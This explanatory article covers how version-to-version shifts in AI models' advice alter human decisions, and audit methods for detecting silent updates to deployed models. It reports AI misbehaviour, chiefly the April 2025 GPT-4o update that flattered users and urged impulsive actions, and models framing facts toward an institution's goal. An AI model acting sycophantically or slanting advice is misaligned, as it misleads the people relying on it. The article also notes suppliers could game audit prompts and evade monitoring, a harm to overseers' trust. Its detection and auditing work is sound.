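# How Small Shifts in an AI Model's Behaviour Change Human Decisions: Detection and Measurement

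## What a small shift in a model's behaviour is, and why no error shows

A large language model is an AI system that writes text in reply to a prompt, such as a question to a chatbot. People consult these models about pensions, symptoms and purchases, and companies build them into software that acts on the replies without a person reading them. Suppliers often replace the models. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) counted five versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus model between February and September 2026.

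Each new version of a model can change its advice a little. Without saying anything false, it may recommend one of several reasonable options slightly more often than the previous version did, or present the same facts in a different order or tone. A person who asks once gets a sensible answer from either version, and the software logs a normal reply. But across a million people, a different mix of answers can lead to a different mix of decisions. Measuring that effect requires methods from machine learning, the psychology of judgment and the statistics of medical trials.

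### Policies and behavioural shifts

Most language models can give different replies to the same prompt, because the software picks each piece of text partly at random. Researchers call this behaviour a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) writes a policy as π(y|x), the probability that the model produces response y to prompt x.

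Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, while preparing an experiment on pension choices. They gave both models the same table of eleven investment products and asked each model 100 times for a portfolio. GPT-4 Turbo's most frequent portfolio appeared in 32 of its 100 replies and put 30% of the money into products in the highest risk grade. GPT-4o's most frequent portfolio appeared in 16 replies and put 10% into those products. Neither portfolio is wrong, since the right amount of risk depends on the saver. A single reply from each model would have revealed little about how often it recommends each portfolio.

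A *behavioural shift* is a change in how often a model gives each of several acceptable answers, or in how it words them. It is a difference between two versions, so it can't be found by examining a single reply. A *tilt* is a consistent lean toward one option within a single version, and models have tilts even when there is no reason to prefer any option. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, asked 59 model versions to make choices and rankings in which any option was acceptable. In 743 of 1,053 tests, the choices departed from an even split. One model chose the meaningless label "RV" in 47 of 48 usable replies, regardless of its position in the list, while another chose the first option all 50 times. If a supplier replaced the first model with the second, the choices would change almost completely, but all of them would still be acceptable.

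### Why accuracy tests miss a shift

Developers usually compare versions on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and report the share that each version gets right. Gains on some questions can offset losses on others in that score. Satla and Nagaraj found that GPT-4o answered 39 of 50 reasoning questions correctly both before and after they changed the labels on the answer options. But eleven answers changed: five from right to wrong, five from wrong to right, and one from one wrong answer to another. Repeating the original prompt word for word changed four answers, so randomness probably explains some of the eleven.

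In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) reduced that randomness by asking three successive OpenAI models each of 900 questions 50 times. They counted a question as reliably worse only if the chance of a correct answer fell by at least 20 percentage points (for example, from 60% to 40%) and the fall passed a statistical test. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average score on the instruction-following benchmark rose by 1.9 points, yet 8.3% of its questions became reliably worse. Individual answers can also change when the overall score stays the same. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) covers 1,707 comparisons between a model and a copy compressed to run more cheaply. The two scored exactly the same in 145 comparisons, and in half of those, more than 7% of individual answers had changed between right and wrong.

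These comparisons could count correct answers, but many everyday questions have no correct answer, or have several. The dataset in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) contains 26,000 real user queries that have many plausible answers and no single correct one. A benchmark has to leave such questions out or accept every valid answer, so a model's score stays the same when it moves from one valid answer to another. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), different models tended to give different valid proofs of the same mathematical result, so a student's choice of chatbot would affect which method they saw. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) points out that many people put the same question to a few models, so one model's habitual answer narrows what all of them see.

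Even a very large shift can pass a check for false statements. Guo had successive models review the same machine-learning conference submissions under the same instructions. On 183 randomly drawn submissions, the share given an accepting score fell by 52 percentage points between an earlier and a later version of Claude Opus. The two versions still ranked papers in a broadly similar order, with a correlation of 0.73 on a separate set of 57 papers, where 1 would mean an identical order. Most of the difference therefore lay in their thresholds for acceptance. In standardised rewrites of the reviews, the later version listed a median of 27 faults per paper, against 12 for the earlier one. When another model checked those faults against the text of 30 papers, it found support for 83% of the later version's points and 87% of the earlier version's.

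Like selection, *framing* can make true statements lead in different directions, by presenting the same information in different words, order or emphasis. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 model configurations six facts about a decision, three favourable and three adverse, in each of 160 invented scenarios. One prompt asked for a neutral summary, and the other gave the model a role in an institution with a goal, such as raising enrolment. The goal rarely changed which facts the summaries included. For GPT-5.4, the balance between favourable and adverse facts did not change, but favourable facts came first in about six more of every 100 pairs, and the wording leaned 0.20 further toward the institution's goal on a scale from −1 to 1. Calling a maximum cost of $8,900 "just $8,900", for example, changes the impression while keeping the number correct. These scores describe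 the summaries and do not show whether readers then decide differently.

### From a change in the model to a change in decisions

A change to a model leads to consequences in five stages: the model changes, the distribution of its outputs shifts, someone reads an output, what they read affects a decision, and the decision has an outcome, such as money gained or an illness treated. The effect can fade at any stage. Readers may skim past a recommendation, read it but ignore it, or follow it and end up no better or worse off.

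In the pension experiment, Choi and colleagues asked 400 employed adults in South Korea to divide a hypothetical pension balance among the eleven products, then showed each person one of the two AI portfolios, chosen at random, and let them revise. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried through into the final portfolios. Most people (81%) revised, and those who did typically moved about halfway towards the recommendation. People who saw the riskier recommendation ended up with higher expected returns and more volatile portfolios. Their Sharpe ratio, a standard measure of return per unit of risk, did not detectably differ from the other group's, so an auditor who compared only that ratio would have missed that one group was bearing more risk. The money was hypothetical, with a small bonus tied to performance, and the two recommended portfolios were far apart, so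 the 37% can't be assumed to hold in other settings. Advice can also affect people other than its reader. In a hospital trial reported in *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a chatbot's caution about medicines carried through into doctors' prescriptions.

A short formula links the model's policy to the decision rate, meaning the share of people who make a given decision d:

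**Change in P(d) = Σ over y of [π_new(y|x) − π_old(y|x)] × P(d | y)**

The change in the probability of decision d is a sum over all possible outputs y. Each term is the new probability of y minus the old one, multiplied by the probability that a person who receives y makes decision d. For example, a model might recommend option A in 55% of its answers, and a new version in 60%. If people choose A 70% of the time when the model recommends it and 40% of the time otherwise, the new version raises the share of people who choose A from 56.5% to 58%.

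| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that recommend A | 55% | 60% |
| People who see A recommended and choose it | 55% × 70% = 38.5% | 60% × 70% = 42% |
| People who do not see A recommended and choose it anyway | 45% × 40% = 18% | 40% × 40% = 16% |
| All who choose A | 56.5% | 58% |

The share choosing A rises by 1.5 percentage points, which is 15,000 decisions per million users if each makes one decision.

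The *adherence* is how much more likely people are to choose an option when the model recommends it, here 30 percentage points (70% minus 40%). With two possible outputs, the formula reduces to the shift multiplied by the adherence, 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015. With more outputs, the change in decisions is at most the probability that moved multiplied by the largest difference in decision rates between any two outputs. A small shift therefore has a small effect on the average person, and none where people disregard the advice, but it becomes important when many people ask the model.

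The calculation depends on two conditions. First, people must respond to a given output in the same way whichever version produced it. If the new version also recommends A in stronger language, the 70% may rise, and the calculation has to treat the stronger and weaker wordings as separate outputs. Second, the 70% and 40% must reflect the effect of the recommendation. If the model mostly recommends A to people whose questions already lean toward A, many of them would have chosen it anyway, and the gap between the two figures overstates that effect.

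### Counterfactuals, randomisation and the size of an effect

In the example, 580,000 of every million users choose A under the new version. The simplest case is that the update leads nobody to abandon A. Then 565,000 of them would also have chosen A under the old version, and the other 15,000 choose it because of the update. The usage logs look the same for both groups, so nobody could name the 15,000. Identifying them would require knowing each person's *counterfactual*, which is what that person would have decided had the model behaved differently.

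Statisticians handle this with the idea of potential outcomes. *Identifying culture as cause* uses the example of a headache pill, whose effect is the difference between a person's outcome with the pill and their outcome without it. The person either takes the pill or does not, so one of the outcomes is never observed. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and more data on the same people cannot remove it.

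An average effect is easier to estimate. If people are randomly assigned to one of two versions of a model, the two groups will on average be alike in everything else, including their prior leanings. *Threshold‐crossing* explains, for drug trials, that the difference between such groups can then be used to estimate the average causal effect, though it doesn't show whose decision changed. Choi and colleagues assigned the two pension portfolios at random for the same reason.

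Studies report the resulting differences on several scales. The 1.5-point rise in the example is also a relative rise of about 2.7%, since 58 divided by 56.5 is 1.027. Some studies instead give odds ratios, which divide one group's odds by the other's. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. In the example, the odds of choosing A are 70 to 30 when the model recommends it and 40 to 60 when it does not. The odds ratio is therefore 3.5, although people are only 1.75 times as likely to choose A when the model recommends it. *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* warns that readers often mistake odds ratios for ratios of probabilities. The two roughly agree for rare events (below about 10%) but diverge for common ones. Choices between a few plausible options are usually common events, so an odds ratio can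 make an AI model look much more influential than it is.

Any estimate from a sample also carries uncertainty, which researchers usually express as a 95% confidence interval. If they repeated the same study many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* cautions that the 95% describes the method over many repetitions, not the chance that one particular interval is right. For the pension experiment, the interval around 37% ran from 30% to 43%, which excludes both zero and complete adherence. Small shifts are much harder to distinguish from zero. If a study gave each version to 1,000 people and observed the example's 1.5-point difference, the interval would run from about −2.8 to +5.8 points, so the share choosing A could have risen or fallen. With 10,000 people per version, it would run from about 0.1 to 2.9 points.

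### Errors, misinformation, persuasion and intent

A model's behaviour can shift without producing any statement that someone could check and find false, and people can still make bad decisions when the facts they are given are correct. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, had 162 people with self-reported medical training or experience answer medical licensing questions, read an AI analysis and then reconsider. In 19 of 939 trials, the model's answer was correct but the participant changed their own answer to an incorrect one. The analyses differed in content as well as style, so the human study cannot isolate the effect of wording. The researchers then held the information fixed, but used a language model to simulate the decision-makers. Wording made almost no difference to accuracy for the strongest models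 and lowered it by up to 6.4 points for a small one. Because the decision-makers were simulated, these results are at best suggestive about people.

Misinformation is false content, and it can cause a shift in a model's behaviour that remains after the falsehood is corrected. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on false documents, then tested their factual answers and the decisions that depended on those facts. Truthful correction restored the factual answers but not the decisions. A behavioural shift can also occur without any false documents.

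A behavioural shift also differs from persuasion and manipulation, which concern how and why someone influences another person. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes rational persuasion as an appeal to evidence with transparent goals, and manipulation as a deliberate subversion of honesty, transparency and autonomy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers disagree about where legitimate influence ends and manipulation begins. A behavioural shift is a change in how often a model does something, so one can measure it without settling that dispute. In the 55-to-60% example, the model brings up A more often but need not argue for it any harder than before, and users have no way of knowing that last month's answers were different.

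The change may be deliberate, as when a company instructs a model to promote enrolment, and it may also be an improvement. If A is the better option, 15,000 people per million gain from the change. Often it is less clear whether a change is an improvement. On Guo's main sample of 24 papers, human reviewers gave accepting scores in 31% of their reviews, the earlier Claude Opus in 82% and the latest in 12%. The latest model was closer to the human rate, but it was stricter than the human reviewers. Some decisions can also get worse even when the average improves. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, participants answered 45.7% of questions correctly before reading the AI analysis and 57.5% afterwards, but in 2.8% of trials they changed a right answer to a wrong one.

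Training can also produce a shift that nobody intended. In reinforcement learning, developers rate a model's responses and adjust the model to make highly rated responses more likely, so any change in the ratings shifts the model's behaviour as a whole. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Most internal tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in advance seemed to like it, though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI expected "a fairly subtle update" and did not proactively announce it.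 The company began to withdraw the update within days, after early usage and feedback made the problem clear. Users would find it much harder to notice a shift that made a model recommend one pension product five percentage points more often.

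## Detecting that a deployed model has changed

A supplier knows when it changes a model, but everyone else has to rely on the supplier's announcements or compare the model's answers on different dates. Both methods are harder than they sound, partly because the model is only one component of the system that produces the answers.

### Where a deployed system can change

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) divides changes after release into three layers. The *model layer* consists of the weights, the billions of numbers that a model learns in training. Suppliers alter them through further training, distillation (training one model to imitate another, usually larger, model) or quantisation (storing the numbers less precisely so that the model costs less to run).

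The *system layer* is the software around the weights. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions before it receives the user's message. Classifiers screen messages and replies, retrieval software fetches documents for the model to use, and routing software decides which model or server handles each request. A change to any of these can change the model's advice while the weights stay the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a faulty update. Infrastructure faults can also change a model's replies. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites bugs at Anthropic that degraded Claude's replies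 and went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

The *surface layer* covers differences between the places where people can access a model. A company's public chatbot and its API (application programming interface), through which other companies' software sends prompts, can have different model versions, system prompts or filters. Other companies also host the same models. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own API does not. After Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its API in April 2026, Amazon's hosting service listed the model for another 143 days.

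A model's name is a poor guide to which version is running. The name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. Names like this are aliases, which a supplier can point to a new version at any time. A *snapshot* is one fixed version, usually with a date in its name. A company that builds on a snapshot avoids planned version changes, but it still has to trust the supplier not to change the weights, system prompt or filters.

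### What suppliers disclose

A *silent update* is a change to a deployed system that alters what users see and that the supplier does not publicly tie to a named version and date. Abraham and Bucknall built the Silent Updates Scorecard to measure how well outsiders could follow such changes. They used 29 questions to score nine companies that sell access to their own models, and four further questions to score seven hosting services. The nine companies averaged 16.4 of 37 points, or 44.4%. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 points, and Meta lowest, with 8.

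All nine companies gave their versions dated or numbered names, and eight kept a public changelog. The changelogs covered launches and prices more reliably than changes in the behaviour of existing models. None of the seven companies with both a chatbot and an API disclosed which snapshot the chatbot was running, so someone who asks one of these chatbots about a pension in March and again in April cannot tell from public records whether the same snapshot answered both times.

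Seven of the nine companies published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that they were using the model the company had evaluated. OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" but does not specify which of the API's dated snapshots, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", produced them. Anthropic came closest by naming the snapshot, but outsiders could not check that its API served it. Such a check is technically possible, since the hosting company Replicate labels each deployment with a hash, a code computed from its contents, so an evaluator can later confirm that the deployment has not changed.

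One person did all the scoring, and a co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score. Nobody else scored the companies independently, so it is unknown how closely two raters would agree. The findings of zero are more reliable than the point totals because the researchers searched for counterexamples to each of those findings. The scorecard measures only disclosure, so a low score does not show that a company changes its models often.

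Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for disclosure. A large enough change in capabilities or in what the model refuses to do would require a full re-evaluation. A measurable drift in the answers to a large set of prompts would require the supplier to update its documentation. A change to a component, such as the system prompt or the routing, would require a logged notice within a fixed period. The component trigger suits small behavioural shifts best because it applies without anyone having to measure an effect, but it does not cover retraining. The drift trigger would catch a rise from 55% to 60% in how often the model recommends one option only if the prompts included the relevant question and the threshold were low enough. The proposed thresholds are illustrative, and the researchers warn that suppliers could optimise for known prompts while behaviour drifts on others.

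### Comparing answers from two dates

If a change is not disclosed, an outsider can ask the model the same questions before and after the suspected change. *RADE* (2026) defines a simple drift statistic for this purpose, the share of requests for which two versions produce different types of outcome, such as answering, declining to answer or escalating. The paper notes that the statistic misses changes of content within one type, such as when the model still answers but recommends B instead of A.

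Counting how often the recommendations differ does not solve the problem, because a model that answers partly at random also gives different answers to the same question. In the running example, the old version recommends option A in 55% of its answers and the new one in 60%. Two answers from the old version differ 49.5% of the time (2 × 0.55 × 0.45). An old answer and a new one differ 49% of the time, so the disagreement rate falls slightly even though the model has changed.

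A *two-sample test* avoids this by comparing whole sets of answers. The auditor collects one set on each date, using the same prompts, and takes as the null hypothesis that both come from the same distribution. The auditor then calculates the p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. If the p-value is below a chosen significance level, usually 5%, the auditor concludes that the distribution has changed. At the 5% level, an unchanged model will cause a false alarm in about 5% of tests. The test's *statistical power* is the probability that it detects a real change of a given size.

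When the auditor is counting a single recommendation, a standard formula gives the number of answers n needed from each version:

**n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, z₁ depends on the significance level (1.96 for 5%), and z₂ depends on the power (0.84 for 80%). For rates of 55% and 60%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.2475 + 0.24) / 0.0025, or about 1,530 answers per version. With only 100 answers per version, the test would detect the shift about 11% of the time. Because the squared difference is in the denominator, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of answers needed. A rise from 55% to 57.5% requires about 6,200 answers per version, and a rise from 55% to 56% requires about 39,000. Detecting the resulting change in human decisions requires even more people, because their decisions change less than the model's answers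 do.

All 1,530 answers can be replies to one question, but the result then applies only to that question. Repeated testing also makes a false alarm more likely. If an auditor ran an independent test every week on an unchanged model, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year would be about 93%.

### Four general tests

An auditor who counts recommendations has to know in advance which recommendation to count. Researchers have also developed tests for any change in a model's output. These tests differ mainly in the access they require.

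*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) compares replies from an API with a reference sample, such as replies generated from the developer's published weights. In the version that later studies use, the auditor measures how similar two replies are by counting the positions at which their characters differ. If both samples come from the same distribution, replies should be as similar across the samples as within them, on average. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, measures the gap between these two averages. To find out how large a gap chance would produce, the auditor runs a *permutation test*, which repeatedly pools the replies, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the statistic.

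With an average of 10 replies per prompt, Gao and colleagues' method had a median power of 77.4% against a range of distortions. In summer 2024, they then tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a particular model) for four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven produced a different distribution of replies from the weights Meta had released.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one API call per prompt. The auditor must also run a trusted copy of the model, so the method works only for models with published weights. For each of 100 prompts, the auditor gets one reply from the API and generates 100 from the copy. The auditor then uses the copy's probabilities to score each reply by how unexpected its tokens (words or parts of words) are, and finds where the API's reply ranks among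 the copy's 100. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks from all the prompts, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, should be evenly spread. A standard test checks this by adding up the squared differences between the sorted ranks and evenly spaced values.

Zhu and colleagues simulated suppliers that secretly sent some share of requests to an altered model, and averaged the test's power (its probability of detecting the change) over all shares from zero to 100%. The average was 0.86 to 0.90 when the alteration was a hidden prompt designed to disable safety rules. It was 0.39 to 0.64 for models quantised to 4 bits per weight, and only 0.05 to 0.13 for models quantised to 8 bits, a milder compression.

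Some APIs return more than text. With each token, they also supply the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest tokens. This is far more informative than the token itself. If a model's reply were simply "A" or "B", each reply would be a single random draw, whereas the log probabilities would reveal the 55% or 60% almost directly. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", request one token in return, and repeat this on two dates. They average each token's log probability on each date and calculate

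**S = (1/m) × Σ |average on date 1 − average on date 2|**

where the sum runs over the m tokens observed. The values fluctuate even when nothing has changed, because they depend on the hardware and on the other requests that a server is processing. A permutation test shows whether S exceeds that fluctuation. On a benchmark of 290 slightly altered models, the method could detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, meaning further training on a single example.

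Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers reached through OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, returned log probabilities. The researchers monitored 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, which the hosts have not confirmed. Of these, 34 were in models with published weights, and none were in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When asked about earlier suspected changes, two hosts declined to give details, though one said it makes changes regularly.

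Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues come close to the same sensitivity using only the text a model produces. Their method, Border Input tracking (B3IT), depends on *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's replies are. Near zero, the model almost always produces its most likely token, so most prompts give a constant reply that a small change in the model would not alter. For a few prompts, called Border Inputs, the model's internal scores for the top two tokens are nearly equal. If the scores differ by Δ, the leading token's probability at temperature T is 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/T)). A tie gives 50%. At a temperature of 0.001, a gap of just 0.01 raises the probability to 99.995%, so a tiny change in the weights can turn varied replies into constant ones.

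To find Border Inputs, the researchers send many very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that produce more than one reply. They sample each of these 50 times as a reference, then later send five of them three times each and compare the mix of replies. They found at least one Border Input on up to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate run, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes. One matched a public changelog entry in which the host, Together AI, redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model.

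| Method | What the auditor needs | Reported cost | Reported detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Text replies and a reference sample | $146 a year | AUC 0.67 |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Text replies and a local copy of the model | 100 API calls and 10,000 local replies per audit | Average power 0.05 to 0.90, depending on the change |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities for one token | $0.14 a year | AUC 0.92 |
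| Border Input tracking | Text replies at the lowest temperature | $2.20 a year | AUC 0.90 |

The yearly costs are for hourly sampling at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. The AUC is the probability that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Model equality testing does worse here than you might expect from its 77.4% power because the benchmark contains much smaller changes. The last two figures come from different sets of models, all with at most nine billion weights, and are not strictly comparable.

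### False alarms from ordinary serving choices

Two hosts can serve the same weights and still produce different text, because they choose their own temperatures, default system prompts and penalties for repeated words, usually without documenting them. Even a formatting difference can lead a test to report a change. When Zhu and colleagues applied model equality testing to a Mistral model on the Hugging Face service, the test found a difference in every trial. The service was omitting the space at the start of each reply. After the researchers restored the space, the test found a difference in 21% of trials.

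*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that uses five prompts, each requesting a choice from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours. The test sends each prompt 50 times and compares how often each answer appears with stored counts from a trusted endpoint. An audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models priced, and the test separated different models well, including models from the same family. The researchers then changed only a model's settings. Telling DeepSeek Flash to answer directly, or in lowercase, made the test report a difference in at least 99% of audits. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of audits under each of the minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt.

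An auditor can allow for this by widening the null hypothesis to include every legitimate way of serving the model, but this reduces the test's power. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) calibrated several tests against 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. With 200 requests, model equality testing and the rank-based test then had no power to detect a supplier that secretly sent 10% of requests to another model. Their own method, which requires the model's weights, finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch of replies, then counts the replies that still look unusual at that temperature. It wrongly flagged the 26 honest endpoints in at most 6.9% of audits. In 13 of 16 settings, it detected the 10% substitution at least 69% of the time.

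These studies treat an alarm as false if the supplier is serving the advertised model, but the same alarm may be correct for someone concerned with decisions. Suppose a recommendation depends on a choice between two tokens, and the model picks A with a probability of 55% at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises that probability to 60% (0.55² divided by 0.55² + 0.45²). This produces the shift in the running example without changing the weights. The method of Mei and colleagues is designed to tolerate such changes because it looks for substituted models. An auditor who wants to know whether advice has changed should test the service with the settings its users receive.

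### Detecting a change that matters

The most sensitive tests can detect changes that affect nobody. One step of fine-tuning may leave every recommendation unchanged, and a different reply to the letter "x" doesn't show that a model's pension advice has changed. Passing a test doesn't guarantee that the model is unchanged, either. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applies model equality testing to unofficial resellers of AI models, cautions that the result covers only the samples tested.

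*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which the auditor decides which behaviour matters and how large a change in it matters. The auditor scores each reply for the chosen behaviour from 0 to 1. Toxicity is one of the paper's examples, but the auditor could also give a score of 1 to replies that recommend option A. The auditor then sets a tolerance, ε, for how far the distribution of scores may move before the change counts.

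The test works like a series of bets. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and, for each batch of prompts, bets on how the two versions' scores will differ, using a small neural network trained on earlier batches. If the versions behave alike, no betting strategy can make the stake grow on average. The auditor reports a change when the stake reaches 20, because the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5% if the versions don't differ. The auditor can check the stake after every batch without raising that 5%, which also solves the problem of weekly testing. To include the tolerance, the auditor divides the result of each bet by e^ε, so that only differences larger than ε can make the stake grow on average.

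Richter and colleagues set the test's tolerance to zero and tried it on three models whose safety training they had partly undone. It detected almost 80% of even the least altered versions, using up to 2,000 prompts, while false alarms stayed below 5%. Larger changes took fewer prompts to detect.

An organisation can use the adherence from the running example to choose a tolerance. Suppose it would accept a change of up to 0.6 percentage points in people's decisions, or 6,000 per million. If a recommendation makes people 30 points more likely to choose A, the organisation can tolerate a shift of two points in the recommendations (0.006 / 0.30). The rise from 55% to 60% exceeds that, but showing that it does takes more data than showing that the recommendations changed at all. An auditor needs about 4,250 answers per version, instead of 1,530, to have an 80% chance that the whole 95% confidence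 interval lies above two points.

The scoring method also determines which changes an auditor can detect. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a test that compares answers by meaning. The test converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" should count as nearly the same answer. The test reports the size of a difference as well as a p-value, which helps an auditor dismiss real but trivial changes. But a test that compares only meaning could miss a change in framing that leaves the facts the same, as when favourable facts moved to the front of the summaries that Giannouris and colleagues studied.

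Companies that build on a model can run such checks before they adopt an update. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic gates for this. If a new version failed set safety or performance standards, the gate would block it until someone had reviewed it. These gates can catch only what their tests measure, and OpenAI's checks in April 2025 had the same weakness.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

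OpenAI knew without a statistical test that GPT-4o had changed, because it had made the change itself, but it still released the sycophantic version. OpenAI describes several kinds of check before a release. Automated evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and those for behaviour generally looked good. Safety evaluations focused on harm by malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and the ratings, preferences and patterns of use it compared looked good too.

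Experienced staff also talked to the model, in what the company calls "vibe checks". The warning that something was slightly off came from these checks, although the testers were not explicitly looking for sycophancy and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and had research under way on related problems, but none of its pre-release evaluations measured it. Managers chose to rely on the favourable numbers despite the testers' unease.

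The A/B test compared the right two versions but measured the wrong outcome, which was whether users liked the replies. The update's new training reward depended on the same kind of ratings, so flattery could raise the score in both training and the test. OpenAI later concluded that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also thought that user feedback, which can favour agreeable replies, had probably amplified the shift.

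OpenAI began rolling out the new model on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff monitored early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night they changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday they began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Within a week, ChatGPT users had received the old model, the new one, the new one with different instructions and the old one again, all under the name GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

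OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy to its pre-release evaluations. It also committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems even when A/B test results look good, and to announcing subtle updates as well as large ones. A sycophancy evaluation would not detect a bias toward one pension product, which needs a separate measure.

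## Measuring which way a model's advice leans

The general tests above can show that a model's output has changed, but not which option the change favours. To measure the direction, auditors use *matched prompts*. They ask two versions of a question that differ in only one feature and compare the answers. The feature might be a brand name, the user's political side or whether a plan is already in force.

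To test whether a model favours pension provider X over provider Y, an auditor can describe two funds, one from each provider, and ask the model many times which is better. The auditor then swaps the providers' names and asks again. If the names made no difference, the model would recommend each fund as often as before, so X's share over the two versions would average 50%. If the model instead recommends X in 70% of replies when X has the first fund and in 50% when X has the second, X's average is 60%, so the model leans toward X's name by ten points. Half the difference between 70% and 50%, also ten points, measures how strongly the model prefers the first fund itself.

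### The even-handedness tests that developers use

AI developers have applied this design mainly to politics. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair consists of requests for the same kind of text, such as a persuasive essay, from opposing political perspectives. A second AI model grades both replies. A pair counts as even-handed if the replies show similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence, so a model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. The grader also records whether each reply acknowledges opposing arguments and whether the model refused the request.

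Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Anthropic's own two models 95% and 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. The score compares paired replies, so two equally one-sided essays can still count as even-handed. Even Claude Opus 4.1, which acknowledged opposing views most often, did so in only 46% of its replies.

Scores have since risen. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the machine-run website The Stochastic Parrot, reports that Anthropic announced a score of 99% for its 5.5 models in October 2026. The website tried 36 prompt pairs of its own on two of those models, and an outside AI judge rated 34 to 36 of the pairs even-handed. Thirty-six pairs are too few to confirm the 99%, since even a perfect score is compatible with a true rate of about 90%.

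OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that also varies how strongly a question is worded. It has about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. An AI grader scores each reply from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI's models scored close to zero on neutral questions and worse on charged ones, especially charged liberal ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because few conversations are about politics.

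Passing Anthropic's test shows that a model can help people on both sides of an argument equally well, but it is weaker evidence of how the model responds when someone asks what to do. In October 2026, the research studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 US midterm races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol recommended the Democrat in 97%. OpenAI objected that the API, which the researchers used, does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The instruction not to hedge also ruled out the noncommittal reply that many users would otherwise get.

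### From arguing a side to giving advice

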